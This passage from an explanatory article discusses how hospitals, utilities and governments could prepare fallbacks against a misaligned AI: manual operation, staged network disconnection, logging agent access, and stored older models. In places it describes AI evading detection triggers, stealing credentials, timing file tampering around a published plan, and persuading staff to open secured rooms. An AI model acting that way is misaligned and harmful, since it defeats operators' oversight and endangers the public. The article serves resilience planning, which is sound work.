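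These machines could handle a hospital's medicines, test results and recent records during the months it took to replace the other computers, but they could not support its normal operations. Industrial controllers are harder to store because each type fits particular machinery. Power and water companies would have to keep their own near the sites where they would be used.

Manual operation needs less equipment but many more people. Staffing one post around the clock takes about five employees, so a water company with 20 remote pumping stations would need about 100 people to run them all by hand. If it has automated the stations and now employs 15, a written procedure for manual operation won't be enough. It could train retired staff, borrow people from elsewhere or plan to run only three stations.

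Engineers can also restrict what software is able to do. For example, a relief valve that opens at a fixed pressure still works if an AI controls the pump. In *The cybersecurity treadmill has a speed limit. AI is blowing past it*, Steffenson argues for identifying the functions that must not fail and putting their worst failures beyond the reach of any computer. He thinks this one-time cost looks increasingly attractive compared with endless defensive spending. He manages research in this field at the Idaho National Laboratory, so he has a stake in the idea, but a mechanical valve has the clear advantage that nobody has to check whether it has been hacked.

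### Communications and the power to disconnect

Under the July 2026 advice, operators should treat every telecom company's network as potentially hostile. They should encrypt their data with a separate device before it enters the network. The connection could still fail, so control rooms also need their own radios or satellite links.

In *How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, Andrew Faulhaber argues that officials from CISA, the Department of Energy, the FBI, the military, the intelligence agencies and state governments should work in one physical operations centre during a major attack. Ireland's health service had to improvise such a centre in 2021.

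Faulhaber's other main concern is authority. CISA coordinates the response to a national cyber emergency but has no clear power to direct other departments. Private companies own most critical infrastructure and, with some exceptions, don't have to cooperate with the government.

Cutting power to a datacentre would raise the legal problems that the Brown University study found and would also stop service to its other customers. In the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) wants datacentres to develop ways to isolate one customer's AI instead.

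Operators can avoid some of these legal problems by deciding in advance when to cut their own connections. The July advice gives an example for a fictional electricity company, which would take five steps as the threat grew:

1. Block employees outside the company's buildings from reaching the control systems.
2. Block remote access from inside its buildings too.
3. Cut all links between the control systems and its other networks.
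4. Cut the less important links to other companies' control systems.
5. Isolate the vital systems completely.

The company should set the trigger for each step beforehand and keep a printed copy of the plan. A hidden AI might not set off any trigger based on signs of an attack, so at least one trigger should come from outside the company, such as a developer's warning that a model the company uses is misaligned.

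### Preparing for a suspect model

An organisation that uses AI should record what each model wrote and what it could reach. Jackson recommends logging an AI agent's identity with its actions, much as companies log what employees do. To be useful in a rebuild, the log would also need the model's exact version, the passwords and keys it held, and the files it changed. The log should be stored where the model can't alter it.

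Suppose a hospital group has 2,000 servers and learns that its coding assistant is misaligned. If its records show that the assistant could log in to 150 of them, responders can start with those and whatever they connect to. Without records, they have to suspect all 2,000. But the records show only the access the hospital granted, and an agent that stole other passwords, as OpenAI's agents did, could have reached many more servers.

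Organisations should also avoid depending on one family of models. The Pentagon, for example, needed seven months to stop using Claude. A second supplier is useful only if its model is already approved, connected and familiar to staff. Buyers need to check which model each product uses, because two products with different names may run on the same one.

Older models could help too, since a model from before the suspect one can't have learned from it. The weights of a trillion-parameter model take up about two terabytes at two bytes per parameter, which fits on a single hard disk. Running the model takes powerful chips and compatible software, so an organisation would need to keep those as well and test them every year. Customers can't download the weights of most of the leading companies' models, so a government could require developers to deposit a copy that officials may use in an emergency.

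An older model would probably be worse at finding flaws than the AI it was meant to defend against. It could still sort logs or translate old code, with people checking the results.

People lose skills they don't use. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues studied experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help with colonoscopies. The doctors found precancerous growths in 28% of examinations before the AI was introduced, and in 22% of the examinations they did without it afterwards. Other changes at the clinics may explain part of the drop. Hospitals could limit the loss by having doctors do some examinations without AI each month, and software teams could do some repairs without AI for the same reason.

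### What governments have adopted

RAND researchers have made the broadest case for this kind of preparation. Jackson expects AI accidents to become a normal part of life, like failures in other complex technology. He wants infrastructure operators to keep a way of running without AI, even though maintaining it costs money. He argues that countries that handle accidents better would keep more of AI's benefits. In his illustration, a country that gets advanced AI later but has 5% lower accident costs eventually overtakes the one that got it first.

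In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient, mainly to avoid conflict with rivals as AI becomes more advanced. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* combines resilience with mutual restraint between countries. Players in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise had asked for similar preparation.

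Governments have adopted some of these ideas, mostly as advice. CI Fortify covers isolation, manual work and practice in replacing equipment, and CISA and the FBI joined the July guidance. The US programme began two months before Jackson's paper, so the paper did not prompt it. In its 2025 AI plan, the White House also promised to improve the federal response to AI incidents.

Several of the arrangements CSIS wants to strengthen already exist, including an informal group that coordinates agencies in a cyber emergency and a national exercise held every two years. It is unclear whether the government has acted on its two larger proposals, a permanent operations centre and more authority for CISA. Jackson's suggestions for logging and for isolating one customer in a datacentre depend largely on what companies choose to do.

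### Objections to paying for a fallback

Preventing a misaligned AI from spreading would be better than recovering from one, so money for reserves might do more good if spent on alignment research or security. Jackson replies that prevention alone is not enough, because accidents will happen anyway. That is true, but funders would still have to decide how to divide money between prevention and reserves.

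As a rough calculation, suppose a wider reserve costs $1 billion a year and would shorten a 50-day national outage by ten days. At $17 billion a day, the estimate based on Maersk's losses, it would save $170 billion in that event, so it would pay for itself if the chance of such an outage was more than about one in 170 a year. Nobody knows that chance, but it isn't needed to compare the reserve with prevention. The reserve would remove a fifth of the loss, so prevention is the better buy only if the same billion would cut the chance of an outage by more than a fifth. Developers already spend heavily on prevention and few countries have much of a reserve, so the first billion for a fallback looks like good value, though the tenth might not be.

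Richard Forno, a cybersecurity specialist at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, considers infrastructure that can run cleanly without outside connections too expensive for many operators, according to ComplexDiscovery's *CISA's CI Fortify Rewrites the Disconnection Playbook for Critical Infrastructure*. Much of the benefit also goes to people other than the operator, such as the patients of a hospital that keeps its water supply, so governments have good reason to pay part of the cost. The United States eventually did this for its rural telecom companies.

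A second objection is that an AI could read the plan. CI Fortify is public, and future models will probably train on it. An AI that knew the schedule could alter files before a company sealed them, or wait until the company had thrown away its last clean copies. Cryptographers design systems to stay secure even if an enemy knows everything except the key, and planners can do something similar with physical barriers, such as keeping a computer in a locked room with no network connection. Companies can also keep the locations and dates of their copies on paper, choose some dates at random and never reuse the oldest disks. An AI could still persuade an employee to open the room, so opening it should require keys held by two people.

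Reserves also age. Batteries fail, stored software misses security fixes, and stored machines may rely on signature methods that later prove weak, as some may after the December 2026 discoveries. A government could replace a fifth of its reserve each year and put the old machines into ordinary use. It should keep a few of the oldest machines sealed to check the newer ones against. Plans go out of date faster than computers, and only regular exercises will reveal problems such as the retirement of the person who holds the keys.

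The hardest objection to answer is that a fallback could encourage people to take more risks with AI. Jackson lists support for the race to more advanced AI among the benefits of resilience. Frelinger and Mueller don't intend their strategy to win or slow that race, but politicians could cite any reserve as a reason to go faster.

Still, companies and governments are already deploying AI quickly without a fallback. The Pentagon, for example, chose rapid deployment before it had a quick way to remove a single model. Withholding reserves would probably not make the Pentagon more cautious, and would leave hospitals and water companies worse off if something went wrong. Governments could reduce the temptation by making preparation a condition of deployment. For instance, a power company could give an AI control of its grid only after showing that its staff could run the essential parts without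 the AI.
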